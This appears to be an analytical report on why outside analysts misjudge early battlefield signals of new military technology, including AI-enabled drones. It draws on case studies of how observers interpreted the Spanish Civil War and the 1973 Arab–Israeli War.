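# Why analysts overlook early battlefield signals of AI-enabled military capability

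## What a battlefield signal is and who reads it

New military technology often gets its first serious use in a war between smaller powers. Armies, intelligence services and independent analysts elsewhere then have to judge how much the result should change what they expect of the next war, and quite often they decide it should change very little. *A Little World War* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a 1938 letter in which Group Captain Douglas Colyer, the British air attaché in Paris (an embassy officer who reports on foreign forces), warned against drawing "lessons of general application" from the civil war in Spain. In 2026, after Ukrainian drone crews had overwhelmed American armoured troops in a training exercise in Germany, some American officers made a similar argument about Ukraine. According to The Daily Wire, they said drones are so deadly there because the front hardly moves, which implies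 that an army on the move would suffer less.

Colyer and the American officers may have been right, since an army that rebuilt itself after every foreign war would waste a great deal of money. Still, somebody has to decide which foreign events matter, and they can err by dismissing an important event or by reacting to an unimportant one.

A battlefield signal is an observed event or measurement in a war that bears on what a technology can do or how fast it will spread. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a history of the Royal Air Force's study of the Spanish Civil War, Armstrong writes that British officers noted that machine-gun bullets set fuel stores alight as easily as bombs did. This looked trivial, but it bore directly on how to attack Germany's oil. The share of drones that reach their targets under jamming (the blocking of radio or satellite-navigation signals) is also a signal. The outcome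 of a battle usually isn't a signal by itself, since armies win and lose for too many reasons.

A "smaller power" is a state or armed group outside the few leading military powers of its day. The term is relative, so it covers Ukraine, whose army is among the largest in Europe, as well as Israel and Azerbaijan. An AI-enabled military capability is a force's ability to do a task better, faster or with fewer people because of machine-learned software, which learns from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote.

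### From an event to a budget

A signal makes a difference only after five steps: an event happens, someone records it, someone interprets the record, an institution accepts the interpretation, and a forecast or budget changes. Most signals fail at one of these steps, often for good reason.

Armstrong's history traces one signal, low-flying attack, most of the way from the battlefield to its readers. Aircraft in Spain bombed and machine-gunned troops on the ground, but Britain struggled to record these attacks. Republican officials apparently took its attachés for Franco's informers, and the Secret Intelligence Service gave no help, so the joint committee that Britain set up in 1937 to study the air war had to piece its evidence together from consuls, visitors and returning airmen. When a Briton who had served with Franco's air force supplied accurate detail on German and Italian aircraft,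 a senior intelligence officer wrote on the report, "Any use to us? If not destroy."

The committee interpreted its evidence on this subject well. It concluded that low-flying attack did more in battle than high-level bombing alone, and that its effect on morale was "out of all proportion to the material results achieved". It qualified this finding by warning that Spain was not a war between "first-class powers", a line that its chairman, Wing Commander Victor Goddard, had agreed on with a superior before the committee reported. In October 1937 the heads of the three services considered the reports. The head of the navy remarked that no important lessons could come from them, and the meeting asked for more study. Very little money followed. In July 1939 a successor committee saw a case for a specially designed aircraft to support troops. The RAF still had none when Germany attacked France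 in 1940, so it sent obsolete Battle bombers, which suffered very heavy losses.

In this case the institution stopped the signal, but a signal can fail at any point. Brent Sterling's *Other People's Wars* examines how American forces observed four foreign wars between 1854 and 1973. It distinguishes drawing a lesson from learning one, which happens only when an army changes its behaviour. Yang's review of the book lists the recurring failures. Sometimes observers cannot establish what happened. During the Crimean War both sides obstructed three American officers, who lost time waiting in neutral areas, and in other wars sending more observers tended to produce contradictory reports. Sometimes a powerful official adopts a disputed lesson because it suits an existing plan, as Secretary of War Jefferson Davis did when he cited the Crimea to justify more masonry forts. Services also dismiss lessons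 that fall outside their current work, or accept two conflicting lessons and spend years on both. Existing preferences distort every stage, starting with the choice of what to record. The US Navy decided that the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had confirmed its belief in concentrated battle fleets, although the Japanese never let American naval officers near the waters off Port Arthur.

### Who the readers are

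Military attachés are closest to the fighting, but seldom as close as one might expect. In March 1938 a minister told the House of Commons that Britain had no appointed military observers in Spain, only assistant attachés on the staff of its mission at Barcelona (Hansard 1938). Others came on short supervised tours. Searle's *Ideology and Total War*, a study of how British officers and writers analysed the Spanish war, describes an assistant attaché from Paris who saw about two weeks of Franco's front and missed the feeling of a real war.

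Intelligence services collect such reports, add what else they can get and pass a judgment upwards. They also compete. Searle found that the Air Ministry, the War Office and the diplomats each read the war in Spain in ways that supported their own policies. Staff planners, the officers who write doctrine and draw up requirements, are the readers whose opinions influence spending. Military scholars supply them with material, some of which takes drones in Ukraine very seriously. A study by the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, described by the news site Task & Purpose, covers the war up to June 2024 and treats drones as central to nearly every part of how Russia fights. In *Innovation and Adaptation*, an article from the US Army War College, Bolton and Nagl count the impact and promise of emerging technology among the war's most important lessons for American forces. Think tanks have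 more freedom to disagree with a service's doctrine, and some send their own people to the front.

People who forecast AI progress are newer to battlefield signals, and mostly they do not study wars. They watch benchmarks (standard tests on which anyone can score a model), the computing power used for training, and the leading laboratories. These are sensible guides to what the best software will be able to do, but they reveal little about what an army has working. The program that steers a small drone has to run on a light, cheap computer in dust and under jamming, and its makers have little reason to enter it in a public ranking.

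A forecaster who knew only about work in the laboratories would probably overestimate the American army's AI capability, and might underestimate the Ukrainian army's. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) drew on service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American and Ukrainian experts. Steckler found that the US military still uses AI mostly in narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base hold back other uses.

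### Missed signals and false alarms

A missed signal is a real and relevant event after which readers changed their forecasts too little. Low-flying attack in Spain is a clear example. A false alarm is an event after which they changed their forecasts too much, either because it had not happened as reported or because they drew stronger conclusions from it than it supported.

Guernica was a false alarm of the latter sort. German aircraft bombed the Basque town in 1937, killing people there, and sensational press coverage wrongly persuaded people around the world that Germany could obliterate whole cities. The historian James Corum, whom Rehman quotes, points out that Guernica was a small town, that the German air force of 1937 could not have levelled a large city, and that its doctrine did not call for doing so. The British and French governments nevertheless expected a city-bombing campaign.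 Harold Macmillan, later prime minister, compared the fear of air war in 1938 to the later fear of nuclear war.

Famous cases like these can't show which error is more common, because cases become famous through what happened afterwards. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that over fifty years observers report 100 novelties from foreign wars, and 20 of them later matter to the great powers. An army takes up 25 of the 100, of which 15 mattered and 10 did not. Historians will write about the 5 it missed, and the army will look as if it overlooked the signals, even though it took up three-quarters of what mattered. Two in five of the novelties it took up were mistakes. The 70 it rightly ignored will leave almost no trace, because hardly anyone will write about them.

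Counting correct judgments isn't enough to assess how well an army reads reports. The army in the example judged 85 of 100 reports correctly, but it would have judged 80 correctly by dismissing them all. One also needs to know how many reports of each kind there were and how serious each kind of error was.

Single cases are also less clear than their reputations suggest. The Battle bombers of 1940 attacked regardless of who controlled the air. A purpose-built aircraft might have done better, or it might have been lost in much the same way.

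### Pilots, guidance software and target lists

Much of the confusion about AI in war comes from using one word for four different things.

| System | Who chooses the target | Who steers | If jamming cuts the radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person | A person watching the drone's camera | The pilot loses control and the attack usually fails |
| Drone with onboard guidance | Usually a person | Software, at least for the final stretch | The attack can continue |
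| Fully autonomous weapon | Software, after a person switches the weapon on | Software | The attack can continue |
| Decision-support system | Commanders, from proposals the software makes | Nobody; it is not a weapon | The system may lack fresh data |

A remotely piloted drone may contain no AI at all. With onboard guidance, the pilot typically marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software then keeps the vehicle in the camera's view and flies the drone into it, even if the picture never reaches the pilot again. That is a narrow skill, and a valuable one wherever jamming is heavy. A fully autonomous weapon does something a good deal harder: with no further human action it has to find a target, tell it apart from everything else in the area, and attack. The person who switches it on still decides where and when to use it. A decision-support system sits in a headquarters, sorting intelligence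 and proposing targets or plans, and its effect depends heavily on how closely the officers check what it proposes. (A loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area before diving on a target, can have a pilot, onboard guidance or full autonomy. The name says nothing about which.)

Onboard guidance and human piloting look alike from outside. A video of a drone hitting a tank rarely shows whether a pilot or software steered the last few hundred metres, and a software update can change which one does without changing the airframe. So an observer can record a strike correctly and still misjudge how much AI went into it. As a rough baseline for 2026, Steckler judged that drones were becoming more autonomous but still needed significant involvement from pilots.

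### Two rival claims

This report tests the claim that outside analysts change their forecasts less than the evidence warrants after the wars of smaller powers. The rival claim is that they often change them too much.

Both depend on whether a result from one war would hold for other armies, terrain and opponents. Discounting a signal on these grounds is sometimes correct. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, cautions that it is "not axiomatic" that NATO forces should adopt Ukrainian practices, because NATO is preparing its first wave of troops to retake ground from Russia in 2028, whereas Ukrainian units are fitting out a third or fourth wave to wear the enemy down. A critic can dispute that argument because it names the condition that differs. "Not a first-class power" is much harder to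 dispute because it ranks the combatants without explaining why rank should change what a low-flying aircraft does to a column of men.

Evidence that analysts underweighted a signal would be dated forecasts that barely changed after a small war, followed by a larger army getting roughly the same result from the same technology. The case would be stronger if analysts had dismissed the signal in vague terms, or if observers near the fighting were right more often than their superiors at home. Evidence that analysts over-read a signal would be forecasts that jumped and then fell back because a cheap countermeasure appeared, the original victim had been unusually weak, or nobody could confirm the event. Both judgments require forecasts written before the outcome, ideally tied to indicators, meaning quantities chosen in advance, because people tend to remember their past views as more sensible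 than they were.

A third possibility is that readers have no fixed tendency to underweight or over-read battlefield signals, and instead give weight to whatever agrees with their existing beliefs. Britain made both errors about the Spanish Civil War within a few years. The RAF had built its doctrine on strategic bombing, and its leaders gave little weight to the evidence for ground attack while fear of the bomber grew. When bombing in Spain disappointed, Armstrong notes, the official explanation in 1939 was that the air forces there had been too weak or had used their opportunities badly. If readers generally behave this way, any tally of errors should record what the reader believed before the war.

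## The Spanish Civil War, 1936–39: the same battles read in different ways

The war began in July 1936, when part of the Spanish army rose against the Republic's elected left-wing government. Germany and Italy sent aircraft, tanks and men to the rebels, who called themselves Nationalists and were soon led by General Francisco Franco. The Soviet Union sent supplies and people to the Republic. Britain and France kept to an agreement not to intervene, and the United States had its own neutrality laws, so these three had to judge the fighting from outside. All six countries could study much the same battles, but they came to very different conclusions.

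### What was new

When the war began, Franco's best troops were in Morocco and most of the navy had stayed loyal to the Republic. Hitler sent twenty Junkers 52 transport aircraft. German crews flew up to four trips a day, often with twice the recommended number of passengers, and by mid-September the airlift had moved more than 16,000 troops to the mainland. Rehman calls it the world's first large military airlift.

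Aircraft then bombed towns, and dive-bombers hit troops on the battlefield, jobs that aircraft had done only on a small scale, or not at all, in earlier European wars. The Soviet I-16, a fast single-wing fighter, outflew the German and Italian biplanes until the Messerschmitt arrived in 1937. Armstrong estimates that about 600 aircraft were around the battle of Brunete, near Madrid, in July 1937, with more than 200 in action at once.

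The tanks were small, as the figures that Juntunen (1990), in *U.S. Army Attaches and the Spanish Civil War, 1936-1939*, took from later histories make clear:

| Tank | Supplier and user | Weight (tons) | Thickest armour | Main weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-26 | Soviet Union, for the Republic | 9.4 | 15 mm | 45 mm gun |
| Panzer I | Germany, for the Nationalists | 5.4–5.8 | 15 mm | Two machine guns |
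| CV 33 and CV 35 | Italy, for the Nationalists | 3.1–3.2 | About 13 mm | One or two machine guns |

The T-26 easily beat the other tanks because it had a proper gun. But its armour was no thicker than the Panzer I's, and an American attaché in Paris reported that Germany's 37 mm anti-tank gun could penetrate 33 mm of plate at 500 metres, more than twice the thickest armour in the table. This finding had good transfer, meaning it would hold for other armies, terrain and opponents, because the strength of a steel plate doesn't depend on where the war is fought.

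The battles themselves were much harder to interpret. At Seseña in October 1936, Republican T-26s attacked without enough infantry support, and the Nationalists defeated them. At Guadalajara in March 1937, an Italian motorised advance got stuck in mud while Republican aircraft, mostly with Soviet pilots, attacked its supply lines and reserves. Republican tanks failed again at Fuentes de Ebro later that year. The American attaché, Colonel Stephen Fuqua, noticed that tanks there had carried small groups of soldiers forward, and suggested this might be a new role for tanks.

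### Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union

Germany rotated men through Spain so that many of them would learn from the war. Its force there, the Condor Legion, never had more than 6,000 men at a time, but 17,000 to 19,000 served in it overall. Pilots often served nine to twelve months and then went home to pass on what they knew. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, testified in 1946 that he had deliberately kept sending new people. He was speaking at his own trial, ten years after the decision, but the rotation figures fit his account.

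The legion's pilots had been flying in tight groups of three, which did badly against the Soviet monoplanes, so they switched to loose groups of four made up of two pairs. On the ground, the Panzer I's heavy losses pushed the army towards heavier tanks and tighter combined arms, in which tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft work together to cover each other's weaknesses.

The Germans, too, mostly saw what they expected to see in Spain, and their expectations happened to suit the campaign of 1940. One historian whom Rehman quotes writes that Spain "reinforced" a conviction about combined arms, so the German army evidently held it already. According to Armstrong, James Corum argues that the German air force also had a balanced doctrine before 1936 and used Spain to perfect its methods of ground attack. But the Germans could miss what they did not expect. When the Second World War began,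 their bombers still had no armour and only single hand-aimed machine guns. Many Germans who survived both wars thought that, in the long run, the experience of Spain had done more harm than good.

Italy sent far more men, over 80,000, but it kept whole divisions in Spain for long periods, so the experience spread less widely through its army. Its officers had a theory of fast war with motorised columns and aircraft, but the army lacked the tanks, supply system and junior leaders to carry it out, as Guadalajara showed. Rehman finds that the Italians filed combat reports without analysing them systematically, and blames the regime's concern with propaganda and the services' fights with one another for influence.

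That judgment is a little too harsh on Italian officers as individuals. Juntunen describes an Italian military publication, sent home by an American attaché, that recommended one gun-armed tank to protect every three with machine guns. The army had begun to fit 37 mm guns to some of its light tanks, but better guns did not fix coordination or supply, which were both still poor in 1940–41. In the Italian air force, veterans of Spain trusted what they had seen there for too long. They so dominated the Air Ministry that, according to Armstrong, fighter doctrine stayed on the Spanish pattern until 1941.

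Soviet observers drew the right lesson from Spain, but the army then did the opposite. Officers reported that tanks spread out among the infantry suffered heavy losses and could not break through. Their reports supported Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who wanted large independent tank formations. Stalin had Tukhachevsky executed in June 1937, and the purges removed the analysts around him. Officers returning from Spain came under suspicion for having been abroad. In 1939 the army broke up its large tank formations and distributed the tanks among infantry divisions, the arrangement that had failed in Spain.

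Rehman, drawing on Mary Habeck's history of German and Soviet armoured doctrine, attributes this to political fear rather than ignorance, because nobody could safely argue for an idea that belonged to an "enemy of the people". That seems right, since Soviet designers, whose work was less tied to Tukhachevsky's name, did use the experience from Spain. They gave the T-34 tank thicker armour and a bigger gun partly because the T-26 had done so badly against 37 mm guns.

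### Britain and France had the reports

British officers had plenty of reports on the war to read, but the quality varied. The RAF's intelligence branch began circulating a weekly summary in July 1936, and Armstrong estimates that a fifth of its resources went into studying Spain. Searle found that in January 1937 the War Office admitted its figures for the Madrid front were "largely a question of guesswork". Collection did fail on technical questions such as anti-aircraft gunnery. Officers working on gunnery complained in 1938 that the reports were nearly useless to them because hardly anyone had recorded how high or how fast the aircraft were flying.

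British observers reported the defeats at Seseña and Fuentes de Ebro and correctly concluded that tanks are vulnerable without infantry. The Germans responded to this weakness by giving tanks the radios, infantry and artillery they needed. The War Office instead expected less of tanks. It took the defeats as confirmation that anti-tank guns had the advantage over tanks and that armoured formations had limited use in attack, and it went on spending too little on the communications and organisation of its armoured divisions.

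French attachés were, if anything, more precise. They described how well anti-tank guns worked when placed among the infantry, and how much tank units suffered from poor radios. But the French army's doctrine, the "methodical battle", relied on central control and prepared defence. French planners took the failed tank attacks as support for that doctrine and treated any successful ones as peculiar to civil war.

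The best-known dismissals of Spain deserve a fairer hearing than they usually get. Group Captain Colyer wrote his letter, which Searle's notes date to 3 May 1938, after air attachés had toured Franco's side from 13 to 24 April. He argued that the scale of armament and the objectives were different. The second point was a strong one for an air force that planned to bomb factories, because Spain had few worth bombing, but it was much weaker on low-flying attack.

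J. F. C. Fuller, a retired major-general and well-known advocate of tank armies, visited the Nationalists three times and reported to the War Office. In March 1937 he wrote that "tank tactics are conspicuous only through their absence," a passage quoted in Black's *What military lessons can we learn from Ukraine?* Fuller thought there was little to learn because tactics depend on training and most of the soldiers had none. He belonged to the British Union of Fascists and wrote propaganda for Franco, which could have biased his reports, but that bias would have favoured praise for the Nationalists' tanks, and he offered none.

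Fuller also had a professional reason to set Spain aside. If its tank battles were a fair sample, they counted against the mechanised armies he had spent years promoting. American supporters of the tank dismissed the evidence from Spain too. According to Brent Sterling, whom Rehman quotes, they objected that the country had too many hills, vineyards, trees and small villages to be a fair test. In 1940 the German army showed that massed tanks could win a campaign, so Fuller and the Americans had kept a correct view of tanks partly by refusing to learn from Spain.

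Observers who took the battles at face value made worse predictions. In December 1936, within two months of Seseña, *Lessons of War* (1936), a dispatch in the Taranaki Central Press, called the Russian tanks disappointing and said machine guns and rifles would probably be the chief weapons of any future war. Major-General A. C. Temperley, military correspondent of the *Daily Telegraph*, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in October 1937 that the fighting had confirmed the growing strength of the defence. He compared guns and armour to a seesaw, and thought no invention in sight would tip it back towards the attacker.

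In *War in Spain*, a newspaper article that a New Zealand paper reprinted in April 1938, Temperley described the attacking tanks as "few in number and badly handled" and thought it premature to discredit the tank. Yet he gave the increasing power of the defence as the war's "first and most unmistakable lesson". If the tanks were few and badly handled, their defeat was poor evidence of how a large, well-handled force would do.

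Tom Wintringham, a British communist who had fought in Spain as an officer of the International Brigades, predicted in October 1939 that determined infantry could stop a German armoured breakthrough in the west. Seven months later German tanks broke through in France. Ferdinand Otto Miksche, a Czech officer on the Republican staff, had watched 120 T-26s attack at Brunete and concluded the opposite, that future wars would be decided by massed tanks with air support. Searle rightly admires Miksche's judgment, but Miksche published it in 1941, after the fall of France, too late to count as a forecast.

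Britain and France gave too much weight to the defeats of tanks in Spain and ignored the explanation in their own reports. The usual story that they ignored Spain is therefore at best half true for armour.

### What the British used and what they refused

The War Office did learn something about defence from Spain, and sped up its purchases of the two-pounder anti-tank gun. Even this lesson may soon have gone out of date. Henry Reilly, an American reserve general who spent seven months in Spain as a correspondent, wrote to Washington in the autumn of 1938 that nobody in Spain wanted a 37 mm gun any longer. German, Italian and Spanish soldiers had asked for at least 65 mm. The two-pounder was only slightly larger than the 37 mm gun, at 40 mm. Other reports praised the 37 mm gun, and both views were probably correct, because it was ample against the tanks in Spain but would soon be too weak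 for the ones that designers were drawing up in response.

The RAF learned about armour plate from the war in Spain. Its officers asked what protection aircraft there carried, and intelligence confirmed that some Nationalist ground-attack aircraft had armour. By October 1939 every Hurricane and half the Spitfires had it, while German fighters had none. The RAF also ordered a 1,000-pound bomb in 1938, after reports from Spain suggested that its 500-pound bomb, then its largest, was too small for some targets.

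The RAF treated evidence from Spain differently when it touched its main mission, the strategic bombing of an enemy's homeland. In 1938 an Air Staff officer wrote that bombers had become so fast that close defences could not be relied on. Air Commodore John Slessor, the director of plans, objected that experience in Spain "by no means bears out that statement". When the army wanted more aircraft to support its troops, Slessor replied that Spain was a poor guide to a war between two well-equipped armies. One can defend both replies, since heavy ground fire would cause greater losses in low-flying attacks against a good army, and Slessor did accept that the method had come to stay. But both replies suited the RAF, which wanted to keep its bombers for its own purposes rather than the army's.

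The RAF made a clearer mistake about fighter escorts. Both sides in Spain sent fighters to protect their bombers, sometimes in large numbers, and reports of this reached London. In June 1937 the RAF's Air Fighting Committee discussed the reports and rejected the single-seat fighter as an escort. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, thought that escorts made sense only in a short-range war where fighters were cheap and bombers scarce. The deputy chief of the air staff had already called the idea "essentially defective" after a visit to Berlin, where German officers told him that conditions in Spain were peculiar.

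Those officers belonged to an air force that was escorting its own bombers in Spain. The British had similarly conflicting evidence about ground attack. A committee report of July 1939 supported the RAF's policy by citing the German air chief's view that aircraft should not bombard the front line. The same report recorded that Germany had developed a special aircraft for close support. The aircraft was probably better evidence of German beliefs, since what a rival buys usually reveals more than what it tells foreign visitors.

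### What people saw in the bombing of towns

People feared bombers before the war began. Stanley Baldwin, three times Britain's prime minister, had said that the bomber would always get through, and the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet had argued that bombing would break a nation's will. Newsreels from Madrid, Barcelona and Guernica seemed to prove them right. The false alarm over Guernica strengthened the fear of a "knock-out blow", a decisive German air attack in the first days of a war, and Corum argues that this alarm helped Hitler before 1939.

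There was contrary evidence. Republican fighters made bombing much less effective over Madrid in 1936–37 when they had adequate warning. Some British observers also reported that civilians stood up to bombing better than expected, but their analyses got less attention than dramatic press stories. Dissent was difficult inside the Air Ministry. Wing Commander Goddard, who ran the section that studied Germany, later recalled that he had to give a monthly lecture on the effects of an all-out attack on London and was ordered not to present any other German plan as more likely.

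Armstrong cites an official history that suggests another reason the estimate survived. If the chiefs' deputies had concluded from Spain in 1939 that bombing was weak, they would have had to lower their estimate of the German threat. They would presumably also have had to ask what Britain's own bombers could do.

Observers elsewhere drew other conclusions from the same raids. The Soviet air general Lapchinsky, once an admirer of Douhet, decided after Madrid and Guernica that strategic bombing could work only once the enemy's army was beaten. The Soviet Union disbanded its heavy bomber fleet, then the only one in Europe, and concentrated on supporting troops. In the United States, Brigadier General Henry "Hap" Arnold of the Army Air Corps noted that nobody had tried strategic bombing in Spain, because the conflict was a civil war, and advised against drawing lessons from the war.

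Overrating the bomber gave the British government a strong reason to improve its air defences, which it badly needed in 1940. But the same error did harm in 1938, when ministers who feared a bombing attack were deciding how far they could safely resist Germany.

### Two verdicts on the Americans

Historians disagree about how well the US Army interpreted the war. Rehman ranks American engagement as the weakest among the three democracies. In Rehman's account, neutrality laws limited access, the attachés sent general remarks rather than detailed analysis, and doctrine hardly changed. Mitchell (2026), in *The Rain in Spain Falls Harder on Ukraine*, credits American army observers with the most relevant conclusions after the Germans. Mitchell writes that by 1939 these observers expected tactical airpower, artillery, tanks and mobile infantry to work together.

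Juntunen's thesis is useful because it is based on the attachés' own reports. In January 1938 the army had only 32 attachés and assistants to cover 46 countries, and none had formal intelligence training. Fuqua, the attaché in Spain, made at least 25 trips around the country but rarely analysed what he saw. When he asked to join one of the armies as an observer, the War Department refused, partly for fear of "embarrassing incidents". This part of the record fits Rehman's description.

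The rest of the evidence fits less well. Captain Townsend Griffiss, the assistant attaché for air, talked to Soviet pilots and Spanish mechanics and sent clear technical reports. Officers in Paris correctly described the Panzer I's armour and weapons in 1937, although they mixed up the Soviet models. Above all, the attachés and their sources advised using tanks in mass, with infantry, artillery and aircraft in support. In a *Book Review* of a published collection of these reports, Nofi found some inaccurate and a surprising number quite insightful.

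Their superiors listened, at least on paper. The army's intelligence division sent a memorandum giving six reasons for the tank's poor record in Spain to Colonel Adna Chaffee, who became the first head of the American armoured force in 1940. Commanders had used tanks in small numbers and without proper support from infantry and artillery. Anti-tank weapons were ahead of armour. Reconnaissance, maintenance and training were poor, and commanders had sent tanks against villages and strongpoints behind obstacles. Nearly all of these reasons concerned how armies had used the tank rather than the tank itself.

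Mitchell therefore seems right about what the observers concluded, though the claim "most relevant after the Germans" is hard to prove, since the attachés took some of their best ideas from French, British and Swiss sources. Rehman is more accurate about what the institutions did. Juntunen, too, argues that the army had enough information but failed to use it. The Air Corps was the worst case. By 1941 it had no suitable aircraft for close support, and one explanation given at the time was that such aircraft had failed in Spain. Britain's joint committee had studied the same war and concluded the opposite.

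### How a careful observer could go wrong

Some of the war's ambiguity was nobody's fault. There were few tanks. The 120 at Brunete made up an unusually large attack, and commanders normally doled them out in small groups to help the infantry. Even on a high estimate, which Juntunen takes from earlier historians, the Soviet Union sent 900 to 1,000 tanks over almost three years. Crews had little training, often no proper radios, and little artillery preparation before they attacked. The ground was frequently mountainous, with bad side roads. (Wintringham, who had fought on it, rejected terrain as an excuse.)

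The war also changed as people watched it. Miksche thought that its first year resembled the First World War and that by 1938 it had become one of infiltration and fast, deep attacks. Fuller saw hardly any tanks in March 1937, four months before the Battle of Brunete. Most foreign officers made short visits, and an honest report from that spring could be out of date by August.

The participants hid what they could. The American attaché in Berlin reported that Germany treated its combat experience in Spain as a state secret, and sources in Spain said that German crews let nobody within a few hundred metres of their anti-aircraft guns. Even so, General Reilly saw the Germans switch the 88 mm gun from aircraft to ground targets, a tactic that Allied tank crews later came to fear, and his letter reached Washington in 1938.

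In April 1938 the British assistant military attaché in Paris, back from Franco's front, warned that with a little skill anyone could use the war to "prove" any theory they already held. Black quotes the warning and agrees with it, doubting that Spain was much of a rehearsal for the world war. The warning holds at least for tanks. Seseña and Fuentes de Ebro were consistent both with the view that tanks could no longer win against anti-tank guns and with the view that these tanks lacked support. Testing which view was right would have taken an attack by several hundred tanks in radio contact, backed by trained infantry, artillery and aircraft. Nobody did that in Spain, so more reports from the front would not have settled the question, though a large, honest exercise at home might have.

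## The 1973 Arab–Israeli War: a foreign war the US Army studied closely

The 1973 Arab–Israeli War included the large tank battles that had been absent from the Spanish Civil War. On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land they had lost in 1967. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai while Syrian tanks drove into the Golan Heights. Within three weeks Israel had stopped both attacks, advanced towards Damascus and sent troops across the canal. The US Army had done little with its reports from Spain, but it rewrote its main field manual within three years of this war.

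### Missiles on both fronts

Israel had beaten the same opponents in six days in 1967 with tanks and aircraft, and expected to do so again. In 1973, its tanks and aircraft faced guided missiles. The first Egyptian infantry across the canal carried Saggers, Soviet missiles that a soldier could steer by wire into a tank up to 2,000 metres away. Behind them, Egypt had about 60 surface-to-air missile units and more than 2,000 anti-aircraft guns. *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), a classified CIA study released in 2012, explains that the radars worked on so many different radio bands that no fighter could carry enough equipment to jam them all, and that Israel had nothing that worked against the SA-6 missile.

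Israeli commanders made things worse by sending tanks forward without infantry, as they had in 1967. Israel had 293 tanks in Sinai when the war began, and about half were out of action within 36 hours.

Two later works add useful totals to the CIA's. Henkin's *The "Big Three" Revisited* (2022) compares the war in Ukraine with earlier ones, and William Owen's *The false lessons of modern war* is an essay for British Army readers.

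| Loss over 19 days | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli aircraft, all types and causes | 109 | CIA |
| Arab aircraft, all types and causes | 515 | CIA |
| Israeli tanks damaged in battle | 1,064 | Henkin |
| Israeli tanks lost for good (part of the 1,064) | 407 | Henkin |
| Arab tanks, including several hundred captured | About 2,250 | Henkin |
| Israeli soldiers killed | 2,222 | Owen |

Accounts of the war differ so much because some use the larger Israeli tank figure and others use the smaller one. The larger figure includes tanks that Israeli workshops repaired, so quoting it as "tanks destroyed" gives more than twice the permanent loss.

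Israel's aircraft losses were less dramatic than they looked at the time. It flew about 8,400 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) on the Egyptian front and lost 51 aircraft, or 0.61 for every 100 sorties. That was less than half its loss rate in 1967, when Egypt had far fewer missiles. The rate was 1.69 in the first four days, when pilots were attacking the canal bridges, and fell to 0.29 after they gave up on the bridges. Over Syria, where Israeli ground troops badly needed help, the rate was three times as high as over Egypt. The CIA attributed 44 of the 109 losses to missiles, 31 to guns and six to both, which doesn't support Owen's claim that missiles brought down the overwhelming majority of Israel's lost combat aircraft.

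The CIA called Egypt's air defence "dismal" at shooting down aircraft, but judged that it had done its job of protecting the army. Israeli pilots stayed above 10,000 feet, where their bombing was much less accurate. They almost stopped using napalm and strafing, and they could not circle over the battlefield looking for targets. An observer who counted only wrecked aircraft would have missed most of these effects.

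### What destroyed the tanks

Owen complains that much of the writing that followed announced the end of the tank. In April 1976 *Military Review*, a US Army journal, published Jeffrey Record's "The October War: Burying the Blitzkrieg", which is listed in the Army bibliography *Yom Kippur War*. Others made similar claims about aircraft. Ezer Weizman, a retired Israeli air force general, said in 1975 that the missile "had folded the airplane's wing". Henkin quotes the remark as a warning against such verdicts.

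The counts for tanks suggest the opposite. The CIA found that enemy tanks had hit 90 per cent of the Arab tanks destroyed and at least 75 per cent of the Israeli ones. Owen reports that within two years of the war an Israeli general let slip that guided missiles had caused only about 25 per cent of Israel's tank losses. The two figures for Israel nearly agree, but they can't both be exact unless they count different things, because the CIA's figure leaves at most a quarter for missiles, shoulder-fired rockets, mines, artillery and aircraft combined. Missiles probably accounted for somewhat less than a quarter of the Israeli tanks destroyed.

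That is still a lot for a weapon that two men could carry, and it understates the Sagger's effect, just as the count of wrecked aircraft did. The missile forced Israeli crews to change how they fought during the war. They posted one tank in each formation to watch for launches, and they fired at the launch point to distract the operator, who had to keep steering the missile until it hit. The CIA concluded that the Israelis eventually found tanks and infantry got the best results working together, because the infantry dealt with the missile teams.

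Owen calls it a myth that Israel had too many tanks and too little else, since in 1973 it had 50 tank battalions, 50 infantry battalions and 55 artillery battalions. But infantry elsewhere could not help the tanks that attacked alone in Sinai, so the criticism of Israeli tactics still stands. Owen is more convincing about what Israel did after the war, when it expanded its tank force to 90 battalions by 1982.

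The belief that missiles had finished the tank was therefore a false alarm, and one that analysts with the CIA's figures could have corrected by September 1975. Those figures were secret, so the public argument went on without them. (People made the same claim again after seeing videos of burning tanks in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020.)

### How the lessons travelled

On 1 July 1973, three months before the war, General William DePuy took charge of the US Army's new Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC). Doctrine is an army's approved account of how it fights. *Deciding What Has to Be Done* (Herbert 1988), a history of the manual DePuy went on to write, shows that rewriting doctrine was not among his concerns at first. When he wrote to the Army's chief of staff, General Creighton Abrams, that autumn about his main concerns, he covered training, weapons development, budgets and surplus staff,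 but not doctrine. Shortly after the war, Abrams ordered TRADOC to draw lessons from it.

Israel gave the Americans access that their attachés in Spain never had. A joint survey team went there soon after the fighting ended, interviewed Israeli soldiers and collected commanders' reports. Its leaders included Major General Donn Starry, the Army's chief of armour, and Brigadier General Robert Baer, who managed the M1 tank programme. According to a review from Air University Press, Tomlinson's *The Influence of Foreign Wars on U.S. Domestic Military Policy* (2022) treats this team as a main channel for the lessons. Soviet vehicles that Israel had captured provided further evidence. Their air filters let a crew fight through chemical contamination without masks. Herbert writes that this would have given Soviet forces a decided advantage.

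Another group, under Brigadier General Morris Brady, visited the Middle East. In July 1974 it delivered a report on 162 issues, each to go to a different agency for further study. DePuy feared that the report was too bulky to be effective, so he drew his own conclusions from it and sent them straight to Abrams. Henkin quotes his three main lessons: weapons had become vastly more lethal, only a highly trained combined-arms team could cope with them, and training would decide who won.

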